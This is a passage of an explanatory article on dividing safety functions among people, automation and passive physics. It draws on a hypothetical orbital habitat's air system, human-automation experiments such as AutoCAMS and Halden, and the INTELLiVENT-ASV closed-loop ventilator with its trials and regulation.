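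All of the papers on keeping people involved also favor moving tasks between people and machines as conditions change. This agreement is probably due in part to which papers were selected, since many propose adaptive systems of their own. In one, a person and a robot assemble a device together. If the person slows down or makes too many errors, the robot takes on more of the work until the person recovers. In a habitat, the same rule would shift work to the software as bad air slowed the crew, but it might also take a task from someone who had just stopped to think. Most of the papers favor letting the person decide when to transfer a task.

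The review is less useful on AI. Dickerson and colleagues say that the adaptive systems in the papers differ from AI agents only in leaving the final decision to a person. That probably understates the difference. The assembly robot follows a rule its designers wrote for a known set of tasks, while an AI agent can choose a sequence of actions that nobody listed in advance. The usual argument for leaving decisions to people was that machines could not yet exercise judgment. That argument weakens as machines improve, and most of the papers are older than today's AI agents. The argument that someone must answer for the decision does not depend on how capable machines are.

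Dickerson and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not suit plants in which people, AI, conventional safety equipment and natural processes share the work. They suggest starting from every action the plant needs, without assuming who or what will perform it. They have not yet turned this idea into a procedure.

### Giving a function to physics

Sometimes neither a person nor a computer has to act. In a large water-cooled reactor, the nuclear reaction slows as the reactor gets hotter, which keeps the reaction from growing out of control and gives operators time to find the cause. Engineers call this an inherent safety characteristic. A passive safety feature relies on a natural force such as gravity, or on the natural circulation of warm and cool water. An active system needs power, signals or some other outside force.

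Dickerson and colleagues show how automatic systems, operators and natural circulation can work together when a tube breaks in a steam generator, which uses heat from the reactor to make steam. The reactor normally shuts down automatically, and an operator shuts it down if the automatic system fails. Operators then close valves and redirect water to isolate the damaged generator. Meanwhile, natural circulation cools the fuel by carrying water past it, which nobody has to control, though someone still has to check that the water is flowing.

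Passive cooling equipment can still fail through human error. A worker may leave a valve closed after maintenance or reinstall a part incorrectly, and no one may notice the mistake until the cooling is needed. Relying on passive equipment moves some of the human work from the emergency to design, construction and inspection, when people have more time to find their mistakes.

The simplest passive protection in a habitat is a larger volume of air, which slows both the buildup of carbon dioxide and the loss of pressure through a hole. Air pressure can also hold a closed hatch against its seal if the hatch is on the side of the doorway with higher pressure. If the leak is on the hatch's side, the pressure pushes the hatch off its seal, so a doorway may need a hatch on each side. Sheets of lithium hydroxide, the carbon dioxide absorbent used on Apollo 13, need no electricity, but someone has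 to hang them up.

In October 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed new licensing rules for advanced reactors, called Part 53. The draft required applicants to identify their plant's safety functions and document how they had allocated them. According to Dickerson and colleagues, this meant dividing the functions among active equipment, passive equipment and the plant's inherent physical characteristics, as well as between people and automation.

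The NRC approved the final Part 53 rule on 25 March 2026. The rule took effect on 29 April, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes Part 53 as a voluntary alternative to the existing licensing routes.

### Answering for what a machine controls

Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014), in *Measuring Human–Automation Function Allocation*, proposed five requirements for a good allocation, using an airliner's flight deck as their example. Each person or machine must be able to perform each of its functions individually, and all of them together. The allocation must require only reasonable teamwork and must suit the way the work changes over time. Finally, it should result from deliberate design decisions, not from leaving people whatever functions were not automated.

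They also proposed ways to measure common problems, including excessive workload, interruptions and the use of automation in conditions it cannot handle. One measure that is especially useful for life support identifies mismatches in which a machine has the authority to carry out a function but a person remains responsible for the outcome.

Assigning a function to a machine while holding a person responsible for it creates work that a list of functions does not show. If software controls the scrubber and a ground controller is responsible for the air, the controller has to keep checking the software. Suppose each check takes two minutes and the controller must check 15 automatic functions every hour. The checks take up half the controller's time, even though the official allocation assigns all 15 functions to machines. A controller who skips the checks is still officially responsible for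 the functions but is not overseeing them.

When operators are responsible for an automatic function but lack the time to check it or the means to step in, designers can count the checking as a task and allow time for it, or give operators a practical way to intervene. If the function acts too fast for either, designers can move the responsibility to someone else. Pulliam and colleagues observed that when operators cannot control an automatic safety feature, the people who designed and built it effectively control it. It is reasonable for those people to answer for how it behaves, and for the operator to answer only for duties such as inspecting it and reporting faults.

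### Five functions of the habitat

Pulliam and colleagues used the ventilation of a building that houses reactor equipment as an example of a finished allocation. Thermostats switch the fans and heaters on and off. Operators have the thermostats reset each season, keep a log and start the emergency fans. If radiation leaks, operators alone rearrange the dampers, movable plates in the air ducts, to contain it. The next table applies the same approach to the four-person habitat in Earth orbit and adds a column for responsibility.

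| Function | Machines or physics | People | Who answers for it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep carbon dioxide within limits | Software runs the scrubber and can start a standby unit | Ground staff choose the settings and check trends | Ground staff | The work is continuous and repetitive |
| Hold pressure when a leak starts | An automatic valve feeds in gas | Crew inspect the valve and tanks | Designers for the valve's response; crew for inspections | A sleeping crew has only minutes |
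| Seal off a leaking compartment | Sensors help locate the leak; pressure holds the hatch shut | Crew account for everyone and close the hatch | Commander | An automatic hatch could trap someone |
| Repair a failed scrubber | Software isolates the fault and displays data | Ground staff lead the diagnosis; crew replace parts | Ground staff for the diagnosis; crew for the physical work | There are hours to work, and the fault may be new |
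| Decide whether to abandon the habitat | Software estimates how long the air will last | Commander decides, with advice from the ground | Commander | The choice weighs one danger to the crew against another |

The response to a leak has two rows because its parts need different treatment. Feeding in gas is urgent and simple, while closing the hatch requires knowing where everyone is. The added gas maintains pressure until the hatch can be closed. With a hole of 1 square centimeter, holding normal pressure for ten minutes would take about 14 kilograms of gas, so designers would need to provide tanks and a valve that could deliver it that fast.

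Some of these choices depend on where the habitat is. Near Mars, the crew would have to lead the first hours of a scrubber repair and would need the training and diagnostic tools to do it. In Earth orbit, the commander should take over both authority and responsibility for the scrubber whenever the radio link fails, and hand them back together when contact resumes.

The crew's job as a whole in this table still has a weakness because, apart from inspections, the crew deals with the air system only when something has gone wrong. One remedy is to have a crew member switch between the main and standby scrubbers by hand once a week, then confirm that carbon dioxide stays steady. Software could do this just as well, but doing it by hand would teach the crew what a normal changeover looks like, and they would have more than an hour to correct a mistake before carbon dioxide exceeded its normal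 limit.

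## Choosing how much of each function to automate

Once designers have assigned a function, they have to decide how much of it the machine should do. In the four-person habitat, software isolates a scrubber fault and displays the data, and ground staff work out the cause. More capable software could identify the faulty part. It could also recommend a repair, carry out the repair once someone approves, or carry it out unless someone objects.

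| Option | What the software does | What the person does | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose only | Names the faulty part | Checks the diagnosis, plans the repair and carries it out | The scrubber stays off |
| Recommend | Also lists the steps of a repair | Checks the diagnosis and carries out the steps | The scrubber stays off |
| Act on approval | Carries out the steps after someone confirms them | Checks and confirms | The scrubber stays off |
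| Act unless vetoed | Announces the steps, waits for a set time, then carries them out | Checks, and objects if something is wrong | The software acts |

All four options begin with the software's diagnosis, which may be wrong. The software may also stop working. To choose among the options, designers need to know how well people cope with each of these failures once they are used to the software's help. Researchers have studied this in simulations of a spacecraft's air system.

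### The cabin-air simulations

The European Space Agency funded the first of these simulations, the Cabin Air Management System (CAMS). *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000) describes CAMS, which has the same five subsystems as its successor, AutoCAMS. Its faults include a nitrogen leak and an ineffective scrubber. Because the subsystems affect one another, an operator who corrects one problem can easily cause another. Raising the pressure, for example, also warms the cabin.

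The program counts an error when a quantity leaves its permitted range. For carbon dioxide the upper limit is 1.5 percent, or about 11 mmHg, nearly four times NASA's current one-hour limit. The air in CAMS also changes much faster than it would in a real cabin, so that participants can deal with several faults in one session. The results therefore show how people read, think and respond, but not how much time a real crew would have.

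AutoCAMS added an automated aid that diagnoses faults. In the version that Manzey and colleagues used, the readings needed to check a diagnosis stay hidden until the participant clicks on a tank, flow meter or graph, which then shows its data for ten seconds. The program records every click, so the researchers could see which readings a participant had looked at before accepting a diagnosis. For most faults, checking the diagnosis takes two to four readings. In the hardest cases, the readings fit two faults, so the participant has to try a control action and watch what happens.

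Participants also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and simulate a check of the radio link by clicking an icon that appears about twice a minute.

### When the aid stops working

Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared three levels of automation using an earlier version of the same task. At the low level, software guided the operator through the search for a fault. At the medium level, the software diagnosed the fault and recommended a recovery plan. At the high level, it also carried out the plan, subject to the operator's approval or veto. In a tenth of the trials, the software failed completely and the operator had to manage without it.

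While the aid worked, operators diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and reported less workload. When it failed, they took longer to identify faults, and the delay grew more at the medium level than at the high level, which the researchers had not expected. Records of what the operators looked at suggested that users of the high-level aid had more time to study each fault because the aid carried out the repairs, and so they understood the system better when it failed.

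This result seems to favor more automation, but Manzey and colleagues later pointed out two problems with it. The high-level aid always waited a fixed time for a veto, so agreeing quickly did not speed up the repair, and operators could use the wait to check the diagnosis. At the medium level, time spent checking delayed the repair. The difference between the groups may therefore have come mostly from time pressure rather than from how much the software did. Participants also improved a great deal with practice, which makes the levels harder to compare.

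### When the aid is wrong

Manzey and colleagues ran their own experiment without the fixed wait. They trained 56 engineering students and divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. Another had an aid that only gave a diagnosis, a third had one that also recommended actions, and the last had one that acted once the student approved.

The experiment had five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each. Everyone worked manually in the first block. The three aided groups then used their aids for three blocks and worked manually again in the fifth. The aids diagnosed all 18 regular faults correctly. At the end of the fourth block, the researchers added a seventh fault, which the aid misdiagnosed. They had warned participants that the aid was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair.

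The aids worked well in routine use. In the first block, the groups diagnosed between 81 and 87 percent of faults correctly. Over the three blocks with aids, the aided groups reached almost 100 percent, while the unaided group averaged 91 percent. Participants with the fullest aid ordered the correct repair after 20.9 seconds on average, compared with 28.3 and 28.5 seconds for the other two aided groups. They were faster because they accepted the diagnosis more quickly. All three aids displayed the same diagnosis, so the fullest one did not identify faults any sooner.

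They gave up some checking to do so. Across all three aids, participants looked at 97.6 percent of the necessary evidence for the easiest faults but 91.1 percent for the hardest. The drop was largest with the fullest aid, whose users usually looked at the readings but tended to skip the control action that would have distinguished two similar faults.

The wrong diagnosis misled many participants in every aided group:

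| Group | Followed the wrong diagnosis, or made their own wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, recommendation and action on approval | 5 of 14 |

The differences between the three aids were not statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the aids may not be equally risky. The experiment does show that an aid that only offers a diagnosis can badly mislead people.

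Carelessness explains only part of this, because 11 of the 18 participants who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Participants who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it spent about as long as usual. The researchers suspected that the participants who missed the error had looked at the evidence without taking it in, and ran a second experiment to investigate.

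Even so, participants with an aid diagnosed more faults correctly overall. If an aid is right in a proportion r of cases, and 57 percent of people catch its mistakes, as they did here, then

share of faults diagnosed correctly = r + (1 − r) × 0.57

This equals the unaided group's 91 percent when r is about 0.79. On these figures, the aid would have to be wrong in about one case in five before people did better without it. The real threshold might be different, because people would probably check more carefully if the aid failed that often. The average also weights all mistakes equally, but a designer may reasonably reject an aid that prevents many minor errors and occasionally causes a dangerous one.

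Other experiments have found that wrong advice does more harm when the aid handles more of the task. Manzey and colleagues describe one by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots dealt with simulated icing. One aid showed whether ice was forming on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the loss was greater with the aid that recommended a response.

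### The routine-failure trade-off

Experiments suggest that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves routine performance but makes failures worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarizes their 2014 meta-analysis, which tested the idea across 18 experiments.

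For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the systems from least to most automated and the results from lowest to highest. It then measured how closely the two rankings matched. A value of +1 means the result always rose with automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means no consistent relationship.

| Result | Number of experiments | Average rank correlation with automation |
|---|---|---|
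| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The result was clearest for routine performance. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Results for workload and awareness also varied considerably between experiments, and in a few the relationship was reversed.

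The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments comparing aids that only analyze information with aids that also help choose an action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure is weak evidence that letting software recommend actions is the dangerous step, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin.

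One of the two was the AutoCAMS experiment. After the aids were gone, all three groups diagnosed faults as accurately as before, and faster. The groups whose aids had left the repairs to them also became much better at keeping oxygen in range by hand, while the group with the fullest aid became slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues called this evidence weak, but it counted as −0.82 in the meta-analysis, which used ranks and so ignored the size of the effect. The effect was also fairly specific, since participants got worse only at the skill the aid had let them stop practicing.

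According to the meta-analysis, each increase in automation tends to bring some benefit and some risk, and no level offers the benefit without the risk. The experiments do not support the common advice that a medium level is best.

### The dispute over expert operators

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning found only four experiments that used anyone else. More automation improved routine performance in one of the four, worsened it in another and had no consistent effect in the other two. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that results from students with a few hours of training may not apply to experts running complex plants.

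In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning reanalyzed four studies connected with the Halden Reactor Project, an international research program based in Norway. In one study, automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the results for moments when operators had lost track of the plant. They found 17 probable cases, but after experts reviewed these, the researchers concluded that performance had not declined as expected.

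The most direct test used licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) compared four degrees of automation in a computerized system for following written procedures. The crews were testing the plant's pressure relief system when a valve failed to close. The automated procedure could not continue, and the crews had to deal with the valve.

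More automation did not make the crews slower or worse at handling the failure, or change their workload. It improved their awareness of the situation, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems."

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test, for five reasons:

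- The valve failed, but the procedure software did not. Software that helps people manage faults might well help them manage this one.
- The measure of awareness asked operators which plant readings were important, and did not ask what those readings currently were.
- The operators themselves reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
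- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.

The objection about numbers is now somewhat weaker. Jamieson and Skraaning later added results from two more scenarios, which greatly increased the analysis's statistical power, and still found no effect on response time or performance. The operators' reports are harder to interpret. The operators may have sensed a real risk that the scenarios did not reveal, or they may have disliked unfamiliar software.

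The objection about the valve matters most to a habitat designer. A stuck valve that halts an automatic procedure is a realistic failure, and the study is good evidence that automation need not make experts worse at dealing with one. But the crews never had to notice that the software's information was false. That kind of failure misled 18 of 42 people in AutoCAMS, and the Halden experiment provides no evidence on whether experts would do better.

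### What counts as an automation failure

The two sides were partly arguing about what it means for automation to fail. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that some researchers define automation failure too narrowly and others too broadly, and they use three aviation incidents to show what the narrow definition leaves out. They also sort failures into types. In some, the automation itself breaks down, as when it loses power or has a programming error. In others, it works as designed but receives bad data or meets conditions its designers did not plan for. In still others, it works but its users cannot tell what it is doing.

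Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 crashed near Amsterdam in 2009 because a faulty altimeter indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground. The automatic throttle reduced engine power, as it was designed to do at the indicated height, while the aircraft was still in the air.

The habitat's leak valve could fail in a similar way. Suppose a pressure sensor falsely indicates a hole of 1 square centimeter, and the valve feeds in gas as fast as such a hole would leak it. The cabin would pass NASA's upper pressure limit of 103 kPa in less than two minutes, unless a relief valve opened. A sleeping crew could not veto the action in time. Designers could instead have the valve open only when two independent sensors indicate a leak.

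Other researchers have questioned how useful the new categories are. In *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, Mumaw (2024) argues that human-factors specialists should concentrate on how displays show what the automation is doing, including when it "performs as designed" and an accident still follows. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) propose a complementary classification in *Framing Automation and Human Error*. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) points to the limits of the concept of automation failure when people define a system more broadly. If the system includes training, staffing and management, almost any accident could count as an automation failure.

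A short list of specific failures is probably more useful to a designer than an agreed definition. The software that diagnoses scrubber faults might go blank, name the wrong part, rely on a bad sensor, or be in a mode the crew does not expect. A crew that copes well with one of these may not cope with the others.

### Setting the level for each action

A single level of automation for the whole air system would be hard to define and of little use. In another of the Halden studies, experts had classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the classifications against records of what the automatic equipment had done, they could justify almost any classification. They also describe airlines that began with fixed levels of cockpit automation and later dropped them, because pilots combine automatic features in ways that do not form a simple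 scale. Choosing a level for each action is more practical, based on how quickly the action has to happen and how much harm it would do if the diagnosis were wrong.

A veto suits the standby scrubber because starting it is the right response to almost any fault in the main one, and someone can easily switch it off. A wrong diagnosis would waste a little power. The crew can sleep while ground staff find out what happened.

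When finding the cause of a fault, however, the software should offer a diagnosis and show its evidence but leave the decision to people, because a wrong answer could lead the crew to replace a working part and leave the faulty one in place. People have time to check the diagnosis. The fullest aid in AutoCAMS saved its users about 7.5 seconds per fault, and carbon dioxide in the habitat would rise by less than 0.002 mmHg in that time.

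The display should also make checking easy. AutoCAMS participants checked almost everything when they needed only two readings, and less when they needed more. Easier access would not have helped the 11 participants who opened all the right readings and still missed the error. For them, the software might show each actual reading beside the value expected if the diagnosis is correct, so that the contradiction is visible on the screen. The experiments described here did not test this.

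Human approval is most useful when an action could do harm and there is time to think about it, as when software diagnoses a leaking valve and proposes shutting off the oxygen supply. But a confirmation button encourages people to approve quickly, because the repair starts as soon as someone presses it. Designers could remove this incentive by adding a fixed delay before the action starts, however quickly someone approves it. The delay in the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues may have had this effect by accident. In the habitat, ten minutes without an oxygen supply or a scrubber would do no harm, so a delay of a minute or two would have almost no downside, except during a large leak, when there is no time to wait.

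If the crew may have to regulate the air by hand after a breakdown, they need to keep doing some of that work while the automation is available. Controlling oxygen is a good choice, because the level falls so slowly that they would have plenty of time to notice and correct a mistake.

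## Letting a machine adjust within limits people set: ICU ventilators

Asking a person to approve or veto every action is practical only when there are few actions. A patient on a ventilator may take 20 breaths a minute, or nearly 29,000 a day, and the right settings can change from hour to hour. Some ventilators in intensive care units (ICUs) therefore adjust their own settings. A clinician sets targets and limits, and the ventilator makes small changes within those limits without approval for each one.

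Engineers call this closed-loop control. A sensor measures something about the patient, software compares the reading with a target, and the ventilator changes the treatment, which affects the next reading. INTELLiVENT-ASV, a program from the Swiss company Hamilton Medical, is one of the most automated versions. It is for patients who breathe through a tube in the windpipe.

### What the clinician sets and what the machine changes

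According to Hamilton Medical's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2024), the clinician starts by making these choices:

1. Enter the patient's sex and height, from which the software estimates a healthy body weight.
2. Select any of three conditions that apply: severe lung injury, long-term high carbon dioxide, or brain injury. Each one changes the starting settings and targets.
3. Choose automatic or manual operation separately for each of three controls.
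4. Check the target ranges for carbon dioxide and oxygen, and set limits on what the machine may deliver.
5. Set the alarm limits.

The software can then change the three controls as follows:

| Control | Signal it depends on | Automatic range | Fastest routine change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute volume: gas breathed per minute, relative to normal for the patient's size | Carbon dioxide in exhaled gas, or the patient's own breathing rate | 70 to 200% | 1% per breath |
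| Oxygen: its share of the gas delivered | Blood oxygen saturation, from a pulse oximeter | 21 to 100% | Up by a tenth of its current value every 30 seconds; down by a twentieth every 60 seconds |
| PEEP: pressure left in the lungs after a breath out, which helps keep them open | Blood oxygen saturation | 5 to 24 cmH₂O, with the upper limit initially at 15 | 1 cmH₂O every 6 minutes |

An older program, ASV, works underneath these controls and turns the minute volume into a breath size and rate, so it is part of the regulatory layer. INTELLiVENT-ASV does some of the supervisory work by choosing ASV's targets, and the clinician does the rest.

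If the patient is making no effort to breathe, the software raises the minute volume when exhaled carbon dioxide is too high and lowers the volume when carbon dioxide is too low. After the patient starts five breaths in a row, the software normally switches to using the patient's breathing rate. Fast breathing suggests that the patient is tiring, so the machine gives more support. If carbon dioxide rises 3 mmHg above its upper limit, the software goes back to using carbon dioxide.

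Exhaled carbon dioxide is only a substitute for the level in the blood, which is normally 2 to 5 mmHg higher. The gap can be much wider in damaged lungs. In one of Hamilton Medical's examples, the exhaled level is 45 mmHg, a blood sample shows 55, and the physician wants 45 in the blood. The physician therefore lowers the exhaled target by 10, to 35 mmHg. The software could not make this correction because it does not measure carbon dioxide in the blood.

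### Taking back one control

Clinicians can switch any one of the three controls to manual and leave the others automatic. The change takes effect at the end of the current breath. If secretions block the carbon dioxide sensor, for example, clinicians can set the minute volume themselves while the software continues to manage oxygen.

The software does not offer full automation for some patients. Staff must set PEEP by hand if they have selected brain injury as the patient's condition, or long-term high carbon dioxide without severe lung injury.

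A less obvious drawback of switching oxygen to manual is that the software no longer raises oxygen to 100 percent immediately if saturation falls to a dangerous level. The patient loses this protection even if the clinician only wanted to make a small correction.

### When a sensor fails

If a signal is missing or unreliable for more than 30 seconds, the software freezes the controls that depend on it and sounds an alarm. The ventilator keeps delivering breaths. Oxygen, PEEP and minute volume stay at their last settings, except that the software raises minute volume to 100 percent of normal if it was lower. The increase avoids leaving a patient on reduced ventilation when the machine can no longer check the result.

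Frozen settings are reasonable for a stable patient but may soon be wrong for one who is getting worse. The emergency increase in oxygen also stops working, because it depends on the same signal. Automatic adjustment resumes when the signal recovers, without anyone having to confirm it.

### A false oxygen reading

The freeze only helps if the software recognizes that the signal is bad. Suppose a patient starts on the default settings of 60 percent oxygen and a PEEP of 5, which is the automatic minimum. The patient's true saturation is on target, but the oximeter reads 99 percent, above the target range, and reports a good signal. The software responds by reducing oxygen:

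oxygen after n minutes = 60% × 0.95ⁿ

| Minutes after the false reading begins | Oxygen delivered |
|---|---|
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 14 | 29% |
| 21 | 21%, the same as ordinary air |

A patient with badly injured lungs could be dangerously short of oxygen well before the end. The low-saturation alarm would not sound, because the reading is high. A high-saturation alarm would sound only if staff had set it below 99 percent.

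Clinicians could reduce the harm by setting a minimum oxygen level beforehand. The highest minimum they can set, 30 percent, would stop the fall after about 14 minutes. Hamilton Medical also requires staff to use monitoring independent of the ventilator, such as blood gas analysis, and to compare the results. A second oximeter would not always be enough. In carbon monoxide poisoning, an ordinary oximeter can read high on any finger because the error comes from the blood itself.

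A falsely low reading is usually less dangerous than a falsely high one. If oxygen is at 40 percent and the oximeter reads slightly below the target, the software can raise oxygen to 100 percent in ten steps, or five minutes. PEEP may rise as well, but would take an hour to go from 5 to 15. An alarm sounds, and most patients can tolerate a few minutes of extra oxygen. The software raises oxygen almost four times as fast as it lowers it, which is sensible when a shortage is the greater danger.

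A closed loop can also hide a patient's decline. Suppose pneumonia spreads through a patient's lungs overnight and the software gradually raises oxygen from 35 to 70 percent. Saturation stays at 94 percent, so the saturation alarm never sounds. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns about this problem in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). INTELLiVENT-ASV has an optional alarm that sounds when the oxygen delivered exceeds a level staff choose. An alarm set at 50 percent would have alerted staff to this patient's decline. A cabin pressure regulator can similarly hide a slow leak.

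### The first long test

From November 2010 to September 2011, doctors at a hospital in Toulon, France, used INTELLiVENT-ASV on 100 ICU patients until they came off the ventilator or died. Earlier tests in adult ICU patients had lasted no more than a day. In *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients*, the doctors reported that full automation ran for 95 percent of the total ventilation time. For the other 5 percent, they had switched off part of the automation.

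Doctors turned off automatic oxygen and PEEP for a day in seven patients because the oximeter signal was poor, and five of those patients were in shock. Shock reduces blood flow to the fingers, so the sensor is most likely to fail when the patient is very ill. In two other patients, the gap between exhaled and blood carbon dioxide widened, and their blood became severely acidic before doctors turned off the automatic minute volume control.

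The doctors concluded that no safety issues had occurred. That is generous given the two cases of acidosis, although staff noticed them and stepped in. The study had no comparison group, and the unit already had long experience with ASV. Hamilton Medical gave the hospital's research unit 8,000 euros. One author was the company's head of research, and another later joined the company.

The doctors also identified a danger that a person might detect sooner than the software. If a clot suddenly blocks blood flow through the lungs, less carbon dioxide reaches the exhaled gas even as it builds up in the blood. The software reads a low level and reduces ventilation. At 15 breaths a minute, it could cut ventilation from 100 to 70 percent of normal in two minutes. The version they used sounded an alarm only when carbon dioxide or minute volume had fallen to a preset limit.

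### The ACTiVE trial

The Toulon study could not show whether patients did better with automation than without it. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (Sinnige and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this question, called ACTiVE, which ran in seven ICUs in the Netherlands and Switzerland from 2020 to 2025. Patients enrolled within an hour of starting ventilation, and the main analysis covered 1,201 of them.

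The main outcome was the number of days in the first 28 that a patient was alive and off the ventilator. Patients who died by day 28 counted as zero. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, a summary for intensive care doctors, gives some figures that are not in the trial's abstract:

| Outcome | Closed loop | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator-free days (median) | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Days on the ventilator, among survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
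| Died within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Severe shortage of oxygen in the blood | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Needed rescue treatment, mainly turning face down | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The odds ratio for ventilator-free days was 0.91, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.77 to 1.06. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not show that either method was better.

The differences in oxygen shortage, rescue treatment and the rate of severe carbon dioxide buildup all favored the closed loop, but none was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. Without this adjustment, a trial with many outcomes is likely to show a few apparent benefits by chance.

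Ventilation quality, meaning how well breathing stayed within ranges considered safe for the lungs, was clearly better with the closed loop, but the breath-by-breath data came from only 13 percent of patients. The improvement is unsurprising because the software continually adjusts ventilation toward similar ranges. It shows that the controller does its immediate job well, but patients did not spend more days off the ventilator.

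### What a null result means

Botta, Tsonas and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality*, set out the plan for ACTiVE as a superiority trial, which looks for evidence that one treatment is better. They wanted an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 1.5 ventilator-free days. Earlier studies suggested a standard deviation of 9 days, so the number of patients needed in each group was

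2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 9² ÷ 1.5² ≈ 564

Allowing for dropouts, this comes to about 1,200 patients in total. About half the patients ended up with fewer than 17 ventilator-free days, and at least a quarter had none. The results were probably more spread out than the plan assumed, which would have made a 1.5-day difference harder to detect.

Failing to find a difference does not prove that two treatments are equal. To show that any difference is too small to matter, researchers run an equivalence trial, in which they decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then test whether the true difference is smaller. ACTiVE makes a large benefit unlikely in hospitals like these, but a modest benefit or harm remains possible. For survivors' time on the ventilator, the interval ran from no difference to 1.4 days longer with the closed loop.

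The Bottom Line overstates the trial's findings when it concludes that they establish the safety of automated closed-loop ventilation. The confidence interval for the relative rate of death ran from 14 percent lower to 25 percent higher with automation. The trial also excluded patients with unreliable oximeter readings, including those with carbon monoxide poisoning, so it did not test automation on the patients most likely to have the false reading described above.

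The comparison group received good care from staff who followed a protocol for protecting the lungs and checked three times a day whether patients could breathe with less help. Automation might do more for patients in a hospital with fewer or less experienced staff, but ACTiVE did not test this. Doctors and nurses could change the settings in either group at any time, so the trial only tested automation under supervision.

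### Automated weaning

Weaning is the gradual removal of a patient from the ventilator. INTELLiVENT-ASV has an optional weaning function called Quick Wean. When a patient is breathing actively and not too fast, the software gradually lowers the minute volume to 70 percent of normal. It also checks whether the patient is ready for a breathing trial, a test with very little support. By default, the patient must need no more than 40 percent oxygen, breathe no faster than 35 times a minute if an adult, and meet several other conditions for 30 minutes.

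If staff have allowed automatic trials, the software then starts one, by default only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. It ends the trial and restores support if the patient struggles. The physician makes the final decision on whether to remove the tube, partly because the ventilator cannot assess everything that matters, such as whether the patient can cough.

The Toulon doctors cited earlier research showing that closed-loop ventilation shortened weaning in some settings. The ACTiVE plan recommended Quick Wean for everyone in the automated group and left the use of automatic breathing trials to the clinician. Survivors in that group did not come off the ventilator sooner. ACTiVE did not test weaning separately from the rest of the automation, but one reason may be that staff in the other group already checked patients for readiness three times a day, which left less room for continuous monitoring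 by software to help.

### Rules for closed-loop devices

In the United States, manufacturers must follow binding quality rules when they design a medical device. The FDA guidance on closed-loop control is not binding, but it explains what the agency expects to see in an application. It relies heavily on an international standard, IEC 60601-1-10, and covers insulin pumps and anesthesia machines as well as ventilators. The main recommendations on safety are:

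- **Fallback.** The device should detect faults and enter a safe mode without obstructing a user who wants to take over. If safety depends on the user's response, designers should allow for reaction time, access to the controls and training.
- **Alarms and messages.** The device should tell users when it changes mode and why. It should also warn them when it is near its limits or can no longer control the patient's condition.
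- **Limits on treatment.** Designers should consider capping the amount delivered, the total over time and the rate of change. A machine that controls oxygen should never deliver less than 21 percent.
- **Records.** The device should log its mode changes and the times clinicians intervened, so that investigators can find the cause of a failure.

The FDA also asks manufacturers to test whether users can perform the tasks a fallback requires. In its example, a device that delivers a drug loses its sensor and continues at a preset rate. The screen should show how much the patient has received. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter what they gave by hand in the meantime. INTELLiVENT-ASV resumes without such a prompt, which is easier to justify for oxygen than for a drug that accumulates in the body.

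A habitat needs a different fallback for its oxygen supply. If the oxygen sensor failed while the supply valve was wide open, holding the last setting would put too much oxygen into the cabin. A fixed flow equal to the crew's average use, about 3.3 kilograms a day for four people, would be better. The crew uses less oxygen when asleep, so its partial pressure would rise by about 0.3 mmHg an hour overnight, slowly enough that the problem could wait until morning.

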